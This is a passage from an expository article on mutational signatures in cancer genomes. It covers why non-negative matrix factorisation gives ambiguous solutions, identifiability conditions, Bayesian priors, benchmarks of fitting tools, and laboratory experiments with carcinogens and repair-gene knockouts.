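For tumour 1, the left-hand solution predicts 66.7 × 0.7 + 33.3 × 0.1 = 50 C>A mutations, and the right-hand solution predicts 100 × 0.5 = 50. The two solutions also agree on the other eight counts. Process one may therefore have caused anywhere from 67% to 100% of tumour 1's mutations, and the table gives no reason to prefer any figure in that range. If $P_2$ can also vary, the range widens to 60–100%.

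The choice of solution affects some conclusions but not others. A study that compared signature 1's activities with the patients' smoking histories would find the same correlation in all three solutions, because those activities differ only by a constant factor. Signature 2's correlation could change. At $\lambda = -0.2$, its count in each tumour also includes a sixth of the mutations that process one caused, so it could seem to rise with smoking even if smoking drove only process one, though less strongly. A transfer like this could explain why Signature 5 rises weakly with smoking in lung cancer, but so could a real second effect of smoke, and the counts alone would look the same in either case.

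The range gets wider when the signatures are alike. If $P_2$ were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the lower limit for $\lambda$ would be −1 instead of −0.2. At that limit, signature 1 would change only from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.3, 0), but its activity in every tumour would fall by half. Flat signatures also allow more than one solution, because a signature with some mutations in every class stays non-negative when a little of any other signature is subtracted from it.

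### Cones around the data

Donoho and Stodden put the problem in geometric terms in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003). Each tumour is a point in a space with one axis per mutation class. Counts can't be negative, so with three classes all the points lie in a region like the corner of a room, bounded by the floor and two walls. Each signature is an arrow from the corner into the room. The non-negative combinations of the signatures are the points in a flat-sided cone with the arrows as its edges. Factorising the table means finding a cone with $N$ edges that contains all the tumours and doesn't pass through the floor or walls. The solution is unique if only one such cone fits.

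Dividing each tumour's counts by their total takes a slice through this picture. A cone with three edges becomes a triangle, and a cone with two edges becomes a line segment. In the worked example, C>T makes up 30% of every tumour and of both signatures, so the C>A share alone places each tumour and signature on a line. The tumours are at 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, and the walls are at 0 and 0.7. One signature can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other anywhere from 0 to 0.2, because any such pair has all three tumours between them. The true signatures are at 0.6 and 0.1, but any other pair in those ranges fits the counts equally well.

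This also shows that a study gains more from unusual tumours than from a larger number of typical ones. A thousand more tumours with between 20% and 80% of their mutations from process one would not narrow the range, because they would all land between 0.2 and 0.5. One tumour at 0.58 would remove nearly half of the range for signature 1.

### Conditions that leave only one solution

For two signatures, $P_1$ is fixed exactly when both limits on $\lambda$ are zero. The lower limit is zero only if $P_2$ includes a class that $P_1$ lacks. The upper limit is zero only if some tumour has mutations from process one and none from process two. Fixing $P_2$ requires the same conditions with the processes reversed, so both signatures are fixed only if each has a class that the other lacks and each process has a tumour with mutations from that process alone.

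A pure tumour doesn't by itself make the solution unique. Suppose the example had a fourth tumour with the counts (60, 30, 10), made entirely by process one. The first signature could no longer lie below 0.6 on the line, but it could still lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7. An analyst can't tell from the factorisation alone that the tumour is pure, but one who already knew could read the signature directly from its counts. Many remote-sensing algorithms do this with pixels that show a single material, according to a review by Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*.

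For larger numbers of signatures, Donoho and Stodden proved that the solution is unique if each part has a feature that no other part shares and the data include every combination of parts. They tested this on 256 small pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. The standard updates correctly recovered all 16 limb positions. However, the figure's torso appeared in every picture, which slightly violated these conditions, and faint copies of it appeared in several of the recovered limbs. SBS5 may cause the same problem in tumours. If few tumours lack it, other signatures can pick up traces of its pattern.

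Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, found a weaker requirement, now known as the sufficiently scattered condition. With three processes, plot each tumour in a triangle according to the share of its mutations that each process caused, so that pure tumours would sit at the corners. The tumours needn't reach the corners. But an elastic band stretched around them must enclose the circle that just touches the triangle's three sides. For $N$ processes, the circle becomes the cone of activity vectors $x$ that satisfy

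$$x_1 + \dots + x_N \ge \sqrt{N-1}\,\lVert x \rVert,$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the length of $x$. A second, more technical part of the condition requires a little room to spare. For more than two processes, *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) shows that the two parts together amount to enclosing a slightly larger cone.

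Since the circle touches all three sides, some tumours must lie on each side, which means that each process must be absent from some tumours. The solution is unique if the activities meet this condition and the signatures meet the same condition with classes in place of tumours. With only two processes, the condition again requires pure tumours.

It is hard to say how often real data meet this condition. Huang and colleagues showed that checking it is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the number of signatures grows. Fu and colleagues report that the condition very probably holds for random tables if each column has at least $N-1$ zeros, scattered at random. For ten signatures, that would mean each process is absent from at least nine tumours and each signature lacks at least nine mutation classes.

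But biological zeros aren't random, and an unlucky arrangement can leave more than one solution. The doctoral thesis *Non-negative matrix factorization for cancer genomics* (Laursen, 2024) reprints the published version of the sampling paper, which includes an artificial example with three signatures, six classes and six samples. Every process is absent from two samples and every signature lacks two classes, so each column has the two zeros that usually suffice for a unique solution. Yet the feasible signatures fall into six separate regions instead of three points.

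According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the two tables are unlikely to both meet the condition in practice, and usually only one is sparse enough. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies weaker conditions under which some signatures are unique while others can still vary. An analysis can therefore be partly right, which suggests judging each signature in a catalogue separately.

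### Choosing one solution by volume or sparsity

When several solutions fit equally well, an analyst can add a rule for choosing between them. Under the minimum-volume rule, analysts pick the narrowest cone that still encloses the data. They convert each tumour's counts to proportions, then minimise $\det(P^{\mathsf T}P)$, which measures the volume between the signatures, while requiring the product to fit exactly. The idea dates from 1994, but the proof came only in 2015. Fu and colleagues explain that the rule finds the true signatures, even ones without zeros, if the activities are sufficiently scattered and no signature is a combination of the others.

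A method that depends on some contributions being truly zero seems to suit tumours, where some signatures are flat and each tumour seems to have only a few active processes. But part of the evidence for "only a few" comes from programs that drop small contributions by rule, so it can't fully justify the method.

If the activities aren't scattered enough, the rule gives a definite but wrong answer. In the worked example, the narrowest segment around the tumours runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so the rule would return the spectra of tumours 1 and 3 as the signatures. It would treat both tumours as pure, though each is an 80/20 mixture.

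Sparsity rules prefer solutions with more zeros, and the result depends on where the analyst wants them:

| Rule | Signature 1 | Signature 2 | Process one's share of tumours 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truth) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 80%, 50%, 20% |
| Minimum volume, or zeros in the activities | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 100%, 50%, 0% |
| Zeros in the signatures | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 71%, 50%, 29% |

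Preferring sparse activities makes the signatures more similar, while preferring sparse signatures makes them less similar. Neither rule recovers the true tables here, because those tables have no zeros. All three rows fit the counts perfectly, so an analyst would need a biological reason to choose one rule over the other.

A different approach is to describe each signature with fewer numbers. Laursen, Maretty and Hobolth (2022) point out in *A flexible model-based framework for robust estimation of mutational signatures* that, for four signatures in 21 breast cancers, the usual model estimates 464 free parameters from 2,016 counts. They propose signatures in which the two neighbouring bases affect the mutation separately, which takes 42 parameters per signature instead of 96. A blend of two such signatures usually doesn't have this form, so the restriction rules out most of the blends that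 make solutions ambiguous.

This assumption can be tested against the counts and rejected, unlike a choice between equally good solutions. An even simpler form, with 12 parameters per signature, raised the divergence from 1,472 to 4,647, so it was clearly too simple. A mixture of one signature with 12 parameters, two with 42 and one with 96 gave the best balance of fit and simplicity.

### What Bayesian priors add

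A Bayesian analysis gives each possible solution a prior probability before looking at the counts, and then multiplies it by the likelihood. Two feasible solutions have the same likelihood, which cancels when we compare them:

$$\frac{\Pr(\tilde P,\tilde E \mid M)}{\Pr(P,E \mid M)} = \frac{\Pr(\tilde P,\tilde E)}{\Pr(P,E)}.$$

When two solutions fit the counts equally well, the odds between them are the same after seeing the data as before. The counts rule out solutions that fit badly, but the relative odds of the remaining solutions depend only on the prior.

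*Compressive Bayesian non-negative matrix factorization for mutational signatures analysis* (Zito and Miller, 2024) uses two kinds of prior. The program typically starts with 20 candidate signatures, and the first prior pushes a candidate's activities towards zero unless that candidate accounts for more than about one mutation per tumour on average. This sets the number of signatures, but those that remain can still be blended with one another.

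The second prior centres each known signature on its COSMIC version. Zito and Miller set its strength so that a random draw from the prior typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.975 to the catalogue signature. They found that this helped to separate processes that tend to be active in the same tumours, but they say it "does not ensure identifiability". The prior pulls the estimate towards the truth if the catalogue signature is accurate, but if that signature already contains part of another process, the prior will pull new analyses towards the same blend, and their agreement with COSMIC will look like confirmation.

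Refitting takes this to its limit by fixing the signatures completely. The activities that fit best are then unique, provided no signature is a combination of the others, but the ambiguity remains in the choice of catalogue. If a catalogue listed signature 1 as (0.7, 0.3, 0), refitting would assign 67% of tumour 1's mutations to it with a perfect fit, although the true share is 80%.

Priors can also include information about patients. *Bayesian Probit Multi-Study Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for Mutational Signatures* (Hansen, Grabski and colleagues, 2025) gives every signature an on/off switch in every tumour, and the probability that it is on depends on details such as the patient's age and sex. This is reasonable for signatures that other evidence has already linked to age, and it can help to find them in tumours with few mutations. But a correlation with age in the results then comes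 partly from the model's structure, so it is weaker evidence about a signature's cause than the same correlation from a model without patient information.

### Measuring the range in real tumours

No formula as simple as the one for $\lambda$ exists for more than two signatures. Exact calculations go up to four, while tumour studies often use between five and twenty. Laursen and Hobolth handle larger numbers by applying the two-signature formula repeatedly.

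Their algorithm starts from one good solution. It picks a signature and a random partner, leaves the others alone, and calculates the limits on $\lambda$ for that pair. It then draws a value of $\lambda$ between the limits, favoring values near them because those explore the set faster. It blends the signature with its partner accordingly and adjusts the activities so that the product stays the same. One round does this for every signature in turn. The algorithm saves the result of each round, and every 1,000 rounds it checks the range of values each entry has taken. It stops when the average range has almost stopped growing.

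They applied it to the 21 breast cancers that Alexandrov and colleagues used in 2013 and to 24 lung adenocarcinomas. For the breast cancers, the feasible set was fairly small with two to four signatures and almost vanished with five or more. For the lung cancers, it grew as the number of signatures rose towards ten. A model with more signatures isn't necessarily better determined, because there can be more ways to blend them.

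Laursen and Hobolth measure the size of the set of solutions by the average range of an entry in the signature table. In some lung cancer runs with seven signatures, this average range reached roughly 0.01. Each signature's 96 entries sum to 1, so the average entry is also about 0.01, and a typical entry could vary by about that much.

These lung cancers aren't typical, because Laursen and Hobolth chose them for their large feasible set. After applying the algorithm to further mutation data, Laursen concluded that the set is "relatively small" in this field, though still noteworthy in some cases, and that it is larger when signatures are flat or similar. Mutation tables tend to have many low counts, which helps keep the set small, and recording more neighbouring bases makes the tables sparser still. Ambiguity is therefore probably less of a concern for distinctive signatures such as SBS4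 and SBS7a than for flat ones such as SBS5 and SBS40.

The breast cancer result also depends on the number of signatures, which differed between the 2012 and 2013 analyses. With five signatures, there is essentially one best solution, but that doesn't show that five processes were at work. Laursen and Hobolth warn against using the size of the feasible set to choose the number of signatures.

The algorithm may also miss part of the set. With three signatures, its results closely matched those of an established method from chemistry, but with more than four there is nothing to compare them with. It moves in continuous steps from its starting point, so it can't cross to a separate region. In the artificial example with six regions, a single start finds only three. The feasible set also contains only solutions with exactly the same product. When the counts are noisy, solutions that fit slightly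 worse may be just as believable, so even a complete feasible set understates the uncertainty.

### Why restarts and bootstraps can mislead

Running the program many times from random starts is a good way to find the best fit but an unreliable way to explore the feasible set. Laursen and Hobolth found that a few restarts were enough for the lowest divergence to settle in both data sets, but different runs often ended in the same parts of the feasible set and left others empty. Each run stops once the fit no longer improves, and the path it took determines where that happens. A tight cluster of answers may therefore result from how the algorithm searches instead of a narrow range of solutions. Restarts can still give the sampling algorithm better places to begin. In the six-region example, 20 random starts reached all six regions, though restarts are not guaranteed to find every region in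 general.

Bootstrap resampling is meant to show only the effect of chance in the counts, but its results can also depend on where the fitting algorithm starts. Laursen and Hobolth fitted three signatures to the breast cancers, generated 100 new tables by adding Poisson noise to the fitted counts, and analysed each table again. The signatures varied widely when each table had new random starts, and much less when every table had the same ten starts. The noise was the same kind in both cases, so much of the extra variation came from runs ending in different parts of the feasible set.

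Laursen and Hobolth think it may be a problem to use stability to choose the number of signatures, as Alexandrov and colleagues did in 2013. An analyst who sees unstable signatures may conclude that there are too many and reduce the number, when the number was right and the table allowed several solutions. The opposite mistake, taking stable signatures to be the only solution, is harder to notice because a program that keeps returning to one small part of a wide feasible set will give stable signatures with small error bars.

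## Simulated tumours with known answers

Nobody knows how many mutations each process caused in a patient's tumour, so an estimate can have small error bars and still be wrong without anyone noticing. Researchers therefore test their programs on simulated tumours, for which they choose how many mutations each process caused.

A simulation runs the model forwards. The researcher picks signatures from a catalogue, gives each one an activity, and adds up the expected number of mutations in each class. Random draws turn these numbers into counts. The program receives only the counts, and the researcher compares its answer with the activities used in the simulation.

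Two scores measure how well the program found the right signatures. Precision is the share of reported signatures that were present, and recall (or sensitivity) is the share of the signatures present that the program reported. Suppose a simulated tumour contains SBS1, SBS4 and SBS5, and a program reports SBS1, SBS4, SBS3 and SBS40. Two of its four answers are right, so its precision is 50%. It found two of the three true signatures, so its recall is 67%. Scoring extraction also requires a rule for when an extracted signature matches a true one. Zito and Miller count the two as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9.

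### Why the best fit is often the wrong answer

Jiang, Wu and Rozen (2025), in *Benchmarking 13 tools for mutational signature attribution*, compared refitting programs on 2,700 simulated spectra. They made 100 spectra for each of nine cancer types and three kinds of mutation, using COSMIC signatures and activities modelled on the 2020 catalogue. Their combined score adds precision, recall and a measure of how accurately the program divided up the mutations, so a perfect answer scores 3. The three best programs for single-base substitutions had these averages:

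| Program | Single-base substitutions | Doublet changes | Insertions and deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASA | 2.64 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| MuSiCal | 2.62 | 2.57 | 2.68 |
| FitMS | 2.57 | 2.74 | 2.73 |

Jiang and colleagues wrote PASA themselves. Its lead over MuSiCal on single-base substitutions could be due to chance (P = 0.072), and MuSiCal came first on two other measures. For single-base substitutions, PASA led in four of the nine cancer types, MuSiCal in three and FitMS in two.

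The benchmark also shows that refitting is hard because many combinations of signatures can fit the same tumour. Jiang and colleagues took 75 real stomach cancers and the 20 signatures known to occur in them, and tried every combination of signatures, more than a million per tumour. They called a fit reasonable if its cosine similarity to the tumour's spectrum was above 0.969, the median in the 2020 catalogue. The median tumour had 11,189 reasonable combinations. Requiring every signature to account for at least 3% of the mutations removed most of these combinations, but 61 tumours still had more than one, and 11 were left with none.

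Choosing the closest fit doesn't solve the problem. In 99 of 100 simulated stomach cancers, at least one wrong combination of signatures fitted better than the true one. With the 3% rule, the closest fit was correct in only 13 of the 100. The wrong combinations fit better because they also fit the noise, whereas the alternatives in the set of feasible solutions fit equally well.

The invented signatures A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and B (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) show how this happens. Suppose A alone causes 1,000 mutations, and chance turns the expected counts of 700, 200 and 100 into 690, 200 and 110. The best fit with A alone has a squared error of 133. Including 12 mutations from B in the fit reduces the error to 80, although B was never active.

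Judging programs by how closely they reproduce the counts therefore rewards false positives. Three programs in the benchmark minimise squared error and have no rule for leaving signatures out. Their recall for single-base substitutions was about 0.94, but their precision was below 0.62, so more than a third of the signatures they reported were absent. PASA, by contrast, keeps a signature only if removing it makes the counts significantly less likely. Extraction has the same problem. When Zito and Miller simulated data that did not follow the Poisson model, two of the programs that performed poorly, including SignatureAnalyzer, had the lowest reconstruction errors.

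### Flat signatures and small counts

Medo, Ng and Medová (2024), in *A comprehensive comparison of tools for fitting mutational signatures*, began with an easier test, in which one signature caused every mutation in a tumour. Even then, some signatures were much harder to identify than others. Medo and colleagues measured flatness by the effective number of mutation classes in a signature:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right).$$

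A signature's flatness can be measured on a scale from 1, if all its mutations fall in one class, to 96, if they are spread evenly across all the classes. COSMIC's signatures range from 2.7 for SBS48 to 80.3 for SBS3. The programs tended to make larger errors on flatter signatures (a rank correlation of about 0.8), and similarity to other signatures increased the errors further.

A hundred mutations from SBS1 form four tall peaks that are easy to recognise, but a hundred from SBS3 average little more than one per class, so chance can easily make their spectrum look like SBS5 or SBS40. These three signatures are also similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 between SBS3 and SBS40.

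The error falls roughly with the square root of the number of mutations, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many. Signatures that contribute a small share of the mutations are also harder to detect. In a tumour with 10,000 mutations, a process responsible for 2% of them contributes only 200. In Jiang and colleagues' simulated melanomas, ultraviolet damage dominates, leaving even SBS1 with a small share, and seven of the 13 programs missed it in more than half of the tumours that had it.

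The best program also depends on the number of mutations. Averaged over eight cancer types, Medo and colleagues found that SigProfilerSingleSample had the smallest error at 100 mutations per tumour, SigProfilerAssignment at 2,000, and SigProfilerAssignment and MuSiCal at 50,000. Studying more tumours may not make up for having few mutations in each. In one test, SBS40 contributed a median of 55% of the mutations in half of the simulated brain tumours and 42% in the other half. At 10,000 mutations per tumour, all four of the programs tested could nearly always detect the difference. At 100, three of them failed to detect it, regardless of the number of tumours.

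Errors with SBS3 could affect treatment, because doctors may read it as a sign of the repair defect that makes tumours sensitive to PARP inhibitors. Jiang and colleagues cite a study that reported SBS3 in nearly half of lung cancers from people who had never smoked. The same study also used a test that combines several kinds of genomic evidence. That test found the repair defect in only 16%. At least one of these figures must be badly wrong as a measure of the defect, and the SBS3 figure is more likely to be wrong, given SBS3's poor record in simulations.

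### How a default setting changed patient groups

*Mutational signature-based classification uncovers emerging oral cancer subtypes with distinct molecular patterns* (Deneuve, Fervers and colleagues, 2026) investigates why mouth cancer is becoming more common in people who neither smoke nor drink. The researchers extracted four signatures from the exomes of mouth and larynx cancers and used each signature's activity to sort 347 tumours into four groups. Of 64 mouth cancers with no identified risk factor, 60 were in two of the groups.

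They then used SigProfilerExtractor to express the four signatures in terms of COSMIC's. When they sorted the tumours again by their COSMIC activities, the original groups disappeared. SigProfilerExtractor assumes by default that SBS1 and SBS5 are present in every tissue, and it had assigned many mutations to SBS5. Deneuve and colleagues suspected that some of these mutations belonged to two similar signatures, SBS16 and SBS92. They repeated the refitting with MSA, a program that doesn't make this assumption. Given the same list of COSMIC signatures, MSA assigned fewer mutations to SBS5, and the groups returned. Given the whole catalogue, it found SBS92, which is linked to smoking, almost only in larynx cancers from a group made up entirely of smokers.

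Deneuve and colleagues also simulated 500 samples. SigProfilerExtractor assigned too many mutations to SBS5 in these samples, especially in those with few mutations. Many of the real tumours also had few mutations, with a median of 139 in one group and 230 in another.

The simulation is good evidence that the default setting caused errors, but weaker evidence that the new answer is right. The return of the original groups shows that two analyses of the same counts agree, and the first also came from SigProfilerExtractor. The link between SBS92 and smoking is more convincing because MSA was not given data on who smoked. SBS5 is not among the six main signatures in the final analysis, even though Medo and colleagues describe it as present in virtually all samples. Deneuve and colleagues dropped any activity whose confidence interval included zero, which is most likely to remove flat signatures.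 Their correction may therefore have turned an overestimate of SBS5 into an underestimate.

### Whether the catalogue has too many signatures

Some signatures are so easy to confuse that they may be redundant. Pancotti, Rollo and colleagues (2023) looked for a smaller set in *Unravelling the instability of mutational signatures extraction via archetypal analysis*. They started with the 79 single-base signatures in version 3.3 of COSMIC and removed 19 probable artefacts. They then used archetypal analysis to find extreme patterns, called archetypes, whose weighted averages approximate all the others. Combinations of 29 archetypes reproduced each of the remaining 60 signatures with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

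This doesn't mean that 31 signatures are unnecessary, because a similarity of 0.8 is a loose standard. One invented tumour had a similarity of 0.99 to a signature that accounted for only five-sixths of its mutations. Twenty-six of the archetypes are also nearly identical to existing signatures, so the analysis mostly picks out the more extreme members of the catalogue. Signatures that share an archetype can also have different causes. For example, one archetype is the main component of both SBS4, from tobacco smoke, and SBS24, from the mould toxin aflatoxin. Pancotti and colleagues say archetypes should not replace COSMIC's signatures. Their result is more useful as a list of signatures to check, such as SBS12, which has no known cause and a similarity of 0.93 to SBS26.

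The simulations show how similarity between signatures affects extraction. SigProfilerExtractor recovered a set of six mostly flat signatures from 200 tumours in nine runs out of ten, and did equally well with five similar signatures that had clearer peaks. When all 11 were active together, it failed in every run with up to 5,000 tumours and succeeded in eight of ten with 10,000. In these 11-signature runs, stability did not predict success. The average silhouette width, which measures stability, was 0.98 with 200 tumours, although every answer was wrong because the program had merged similar signatures into very stable blends. It was 0.81 with 10,000 tumours, when most answers were right.

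Real tumours may be easier to analyse than these simulated ones. Pancotti and colleagues drew every signature's activity at random for every tumour, so the activities had hardly any of the zeros that help make a solution unique.

### When the model is slightly wrong

In most of these simulations, the counts vary about as much as the program's Poisson model predicts, but real counts often vary more. *Model selection and robust inference of mutational signatures* (Pelizzola, Laursen and Hobolth, 2022) showed that this extra variation makes many programs greatly overestimate the number of signatures. With enough mutations, even a small mismatch between the model and the data becomes statistically significant, and a program can improve the fit by adding a false signature.

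Xue, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Robust discovery of mutational signatures using power posteriors*, address this with a program called BayesPowerNMF. The program raises the likelihood to a power $\xi$ between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\xi(P,E \mid M) \propto \Pr(M \mid P,E)^{\xi}\,\Pr(P,E).$$

Raising the likelihood to a power $\xi$ below 1 gives the data less weight. Suppose an extra signature raises the log-likelihood by 50, while the prior lowers the log-posterior by 20. The signature stays if $\xi = 1$, but if $\xi = 0.1$ the gain shrinks to 5 and the signature is dropped. A small $\xi$ can also remove a real but weak process. Changing $\xi$ does not help separate solutions that fit equally well.

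To choose $\xi$, the program uses four methods to simulate data resembling the real tumours. The first follows the Poisson model exactly. In the second, 2% of each tumour's mutations come from a random pattern specific to that tumour. In the third, each signature varies slightly between tumours, and in the fourth, the variance of the counts is twice the mean. The program then uses the largest $\xi$ that recovers the signatures well in all four.

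Xue and colleagues compared BayesPowerNMF with SigProfilerExtractor, SignatureAnalyzer and SigMoS, the program by Pelizzola and colleagues. BayesPowerNMF had the highest precision and recall under nearly every definition of a match, and the biggest improvement was in recall when the model was wrong. It reported a nonexistent signature in only one of 15 full data sets. With 30 simulated liver cancers, it found nine signatures on average, while SigProfilerExtractor needed 230 tumours to find as many. Robustness can't explain that advantage, because the liver data followed the Poisson model exactly. Xue and colleagues report that lowering $\xi$ makes the results worse when the model is right.

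The test data violated the model's assumptions in the same three ways as the data used to choose $\xi$, which probably favours BayesPowerNMF. Its results on real tumours are harder to judge. In 326 liver cancers it found 25 signatures. Nine of them best matched COSMIC signatures not previously associated with liver cancer, and these nine could be discoveries or mistakes.

### Processes missing from the catalogue

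A program that refits from a catalogue can't report a process that the catalogue lacks. To see what happens to the mutations from such a process, Medo and colleagues simulated tumours with 20% of their mutations from two signatures found only in a newer version of COSMIC, and gave the programs the older version. Most programs assigned nearly all of these mutations to signatures they did have. Recall was bound to fall because the programs couldn't find the missing signatures, but precision fell too. For example, an analyst whose catalogue lacked SBS92 might assign its mutations to SBS5, which is similar (0.88), and conclude that smoking increases SBS5. Three programs that tended to leave more mutations unassigned made this error less, but they did worse in the other tests.

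Medo and colleagues advise against shortening the catalogue to the signatures that seem active, except when tumours have very few mutations. Jiang and colleagues did shorten it, giving each program only the signatures already known in the cancer type being simulated. This common practice prevents many implausible answers. But in their simulations the shortened list always contained every true signature, which nobody can guarantee for a real tumour.

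The test with missing signatures was a late addition. *Fitting mutational signatures*, a blog post by the benchmark's creators, explains that they had planned to use only simulated tumours, where the best programs gave almost the same answers when tumours had many mutations. Reviewers asked for real data, and the team reluctantly agreed. In real tumours with more than 50,000 mutations, the same programs often disagreed widely. The team then varied the simulation's assumptions and found that leaving signatures out of the catalogue produced similar disagreement.

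Missing signatures are a plausible explanation, but the match doesn't prove it. Signatures that vary between tissues might also make programs disagree. The original simulation drew every mutation from fixed signatures in the same catalogue that the programs used, so it could not have revealed either problem. Simulations also can't test whether a signature has a single cause, because the researcher has already assumed that it does. If SBS5 is a blend of several processes, a program that recovers the blend will still get a perfect score.

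## Laboratory exposures and population studies

Researchers can test whether a signature has a particular cause by treating cells with one chemical, or disabling one gene, and looking at the mutations that follow. *Validating the concept of mutational signatures with isogenic cell models* (Zou, Owusu and colleagues, 2018) explains why tumours can't replace such experiments. Nobody controls what a patient's cells encounter over a lifetime, so a link between a signature and an exposure in patients is only an association.

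Experiments also avoid the problem of multiple solutions, because a treated cell culture is close to a tumour known to have only one mutational process. All its cells descend from one line, the researcher has added one process, and untreated cells show which mutations would have happened anyway.

### Seventy-nine agents and one line of stem cells

Kucab, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *A Compendium of Mutational Signatures of Environmental Agents*, tested 77 chemicals and two kinds of radiation, most of them known or suspected human carcinogens. They used a single line of human stem cells, so all the treated cells had the same DNA repair genes. The standard dose reduced the number of living cells by about half. Some chemicals damage DNA only after the liver has altered them, so for 28 of the chemicals the researchers also added rodent liver enzymes.

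Each cell in a treated dish acquires its own random mutations, and most are too rare to detect by sequencing the whole dish. Kucab and colleagues therefore grew colonies from single cells, so that every cell in a colony started with the same mutations. They sequenced 324 colonies and excluded the mutations that the parent line already had.

Untreated colonies still had about 245 new substitutions each, which arose while the cells grew in culture. To find a chemical's signature, the researchers subtracted this background. In its simplest form, with $t_i$ for the average count of class $i$ in treated colonies and $b_i$ for the average in untreated ones, the calculation is

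$$p_i = \frac{t_i - b_i}{\sum_j (t_j - b_j)}.$$

The calculation doesn't use factorisation, so it doesn't require choosing a rank. Kucab and colleagues accepted a signature only if the treated colonies had significantly more mutations than the controls and a clearly different pattern. They also checked how well colonies from the same treatment agreed.

Of the 79 agents, 41 left a substitution signature, and several of these signatures matched ones already extracted from tumours. The signature of simulated sunlight had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the ultraviolet signature, and that of aristolochic acid I, a plant toxin linked to cancers of the urinary tract, had a similarity of 0.99 to its tumour counterpart. The signatures of a group of chemicals found in tobacco smoke had similarities of 0.84 to 0.95 to SBS4, the smoking signature in lung cancer. Different chemicals in this group accounted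 for different parts of SBS4, which supports the earlier suspicion that SBS4 is the combined signature of many substances in the smoke.

The other 38 agents, including hydrogen peroxide, nickel chloride and acetaldehyde, left no substitution signature that met the criteria. They may still be harmful, and may even cause mutations. Acetaldehyde and acrylamide both activated the cells' response to DNA damage, although neither left a detectable pattern. MNNG, which also left no signature, had produced a characteristic C>T pattern in mouse cells. In 31 treatments, the cells had significantly more small insertions and deletions than the controls, but too few to show a pattern when divided among 29 classes.

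Two unrelated chemicals can also leave almost the same signature. The signatures of PhIP, which forms in cooked meat, and benzo[a]pyrene, from smoke, had a similarity of 0.95. Those of MX, a by-product of water chlorination, and benzidine, once common in dye making, had a similarity of 0.96. The signature of dibenzo[a,l]pyrene, another smoke chemical, resembled the one that aristolochic acid leaves in liver and kidney tumours. Kucab and colleagues think the resemblance arises because both chemicals damage the base adenine, not because the patients had been exposed to dibenzo[a,l]pyrene.

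Such an experiment shows what pattern a chemical can produce. To conclude that the chemical produced the pattern in a patient, a researcher also has to rule out other chemicals with similar signatures, or show that the patient was exposed to this one. Kucab and colleagues warn that fitting their signatures to tumours could suggest exposures that never happened, which could have legal consequences for industries that use these chemicals.

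A drug's mutational signature in laboratory cells sometimes differs from the one found in tumours. Researchers had associated COSMIC's Signature 11, which consists mostly of C>T changes, with temozolomide because the signature appears in brain tumours treated with that drug. In the stem cells, 78% of the mutations in the drug's signature were T>C. Kucab and colleagues suggest that stem cells repair the damaged guanines that lead to C>T better than the damaged thymines that lead to T>C. If so, the drug may cause both patterns, and which one appears depends on the cell's repair systems.

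### Knocking out repair genes

Researchers can study DNA repair most directly by disabling it. Zou, Koh and colleagues disabled 42 genes involved in DNA repair or copying, one at a time, in human stem cells, and disabled an unrelated gene as a control (*Dissecting mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures caused by replication errors*, 2020). The cells then grew for 15 days without added mutagen, so new mutations could come only from the damage and copying errors that occur in ordinary growth.

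Only nine of the 42 knockouts left a signature. A spectrum with few mutations can differ from the control by chance, so the researchers resampled the control's mutations at many different totals to see how much the cosine similarity varies at each. They then looked for knockouts outside that range. This test was strict and will have missed some weak effects.

The clearest result came from *OGG1*, a gene whose enzyme removes oxidised guanine. Oxidised guanine can pair with A when the cell copies its DNA, which leads to C>A changes. Cells without *OGG1* accumulated C>A changes in a pattern very similar to SBS18 and to the background in untreated cultures. SBS18 was already thought to come from oxidation, and this experiment linked it to oxidised guanine in particular.

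Removing *UNG*, whose enzyme clears a different kind of damaged base, produced C>T changes with a similarity of 0.88 to Signature 30. But Zou and colleagues doubt that loss of *UNG* causes Signature 30 in tumours, because other researchers had already linked the signature to loss of another gene, *NTHL1*. Both genes' enzymes repair damaged C and T bases, which may explain the similarity.

Five of the nine genes are involved in mismatch repair. Knocking out *MLH1*, *MSH2* or *MSH6* produced nearly identical substitution signatures (similarity 0.99), while knocking out *PMS2* produced a different one dominated by T>C substitutions. Zou and colleagues found the same difference in tumours and in cells from four patients who had inherited defects in *PMS2* or *MSH6*. The 2020 catalogue had linked seven signatures to failed mismatch repair. The knockouts suggest that some of these are variants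 of a smaller number of patterns, though others might appear only in particular tissues or together with a second defect.

Zou and colleagues used these results to build a test for failed mismatch repair, called MMRDetect. It combines the activity of the relevant signatures with how closely a tumour's insertions and deletions resemble those in the knockouts. The test performed very well on 1,294 tumours not used to develop it, but only 16 of them had the defect. In the final version of the paper, *A systematic CRISPR screen defines mutational mechanisms underpinning signatures* (2021), the team applied the test to 7,695 cancers.

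Several things could explain why 33 of the knockouts produced no signature. A second gene may do the same job. Stem cells with broken DNA strands may die before sequencing. Genes that repair the bulky damage from ultraviolet light or tobacco may have had nothing to repair, because the researchers added no such damage. A missing effect doesn't prove that a gene is unimportant. Similarly, removing one data set from a language model's training could leave a failure unchanged if another data set also contributes to it.

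Results from tumours are similar. *Pan-cancer association of DNA repair deficiencies with whole-genome mutational patterns* tested whether the loss of each of 145 DNA-damage response genes could be predicted from the mutation patterns of tumours, and found that it could for 24.

### Factorisation with known causes

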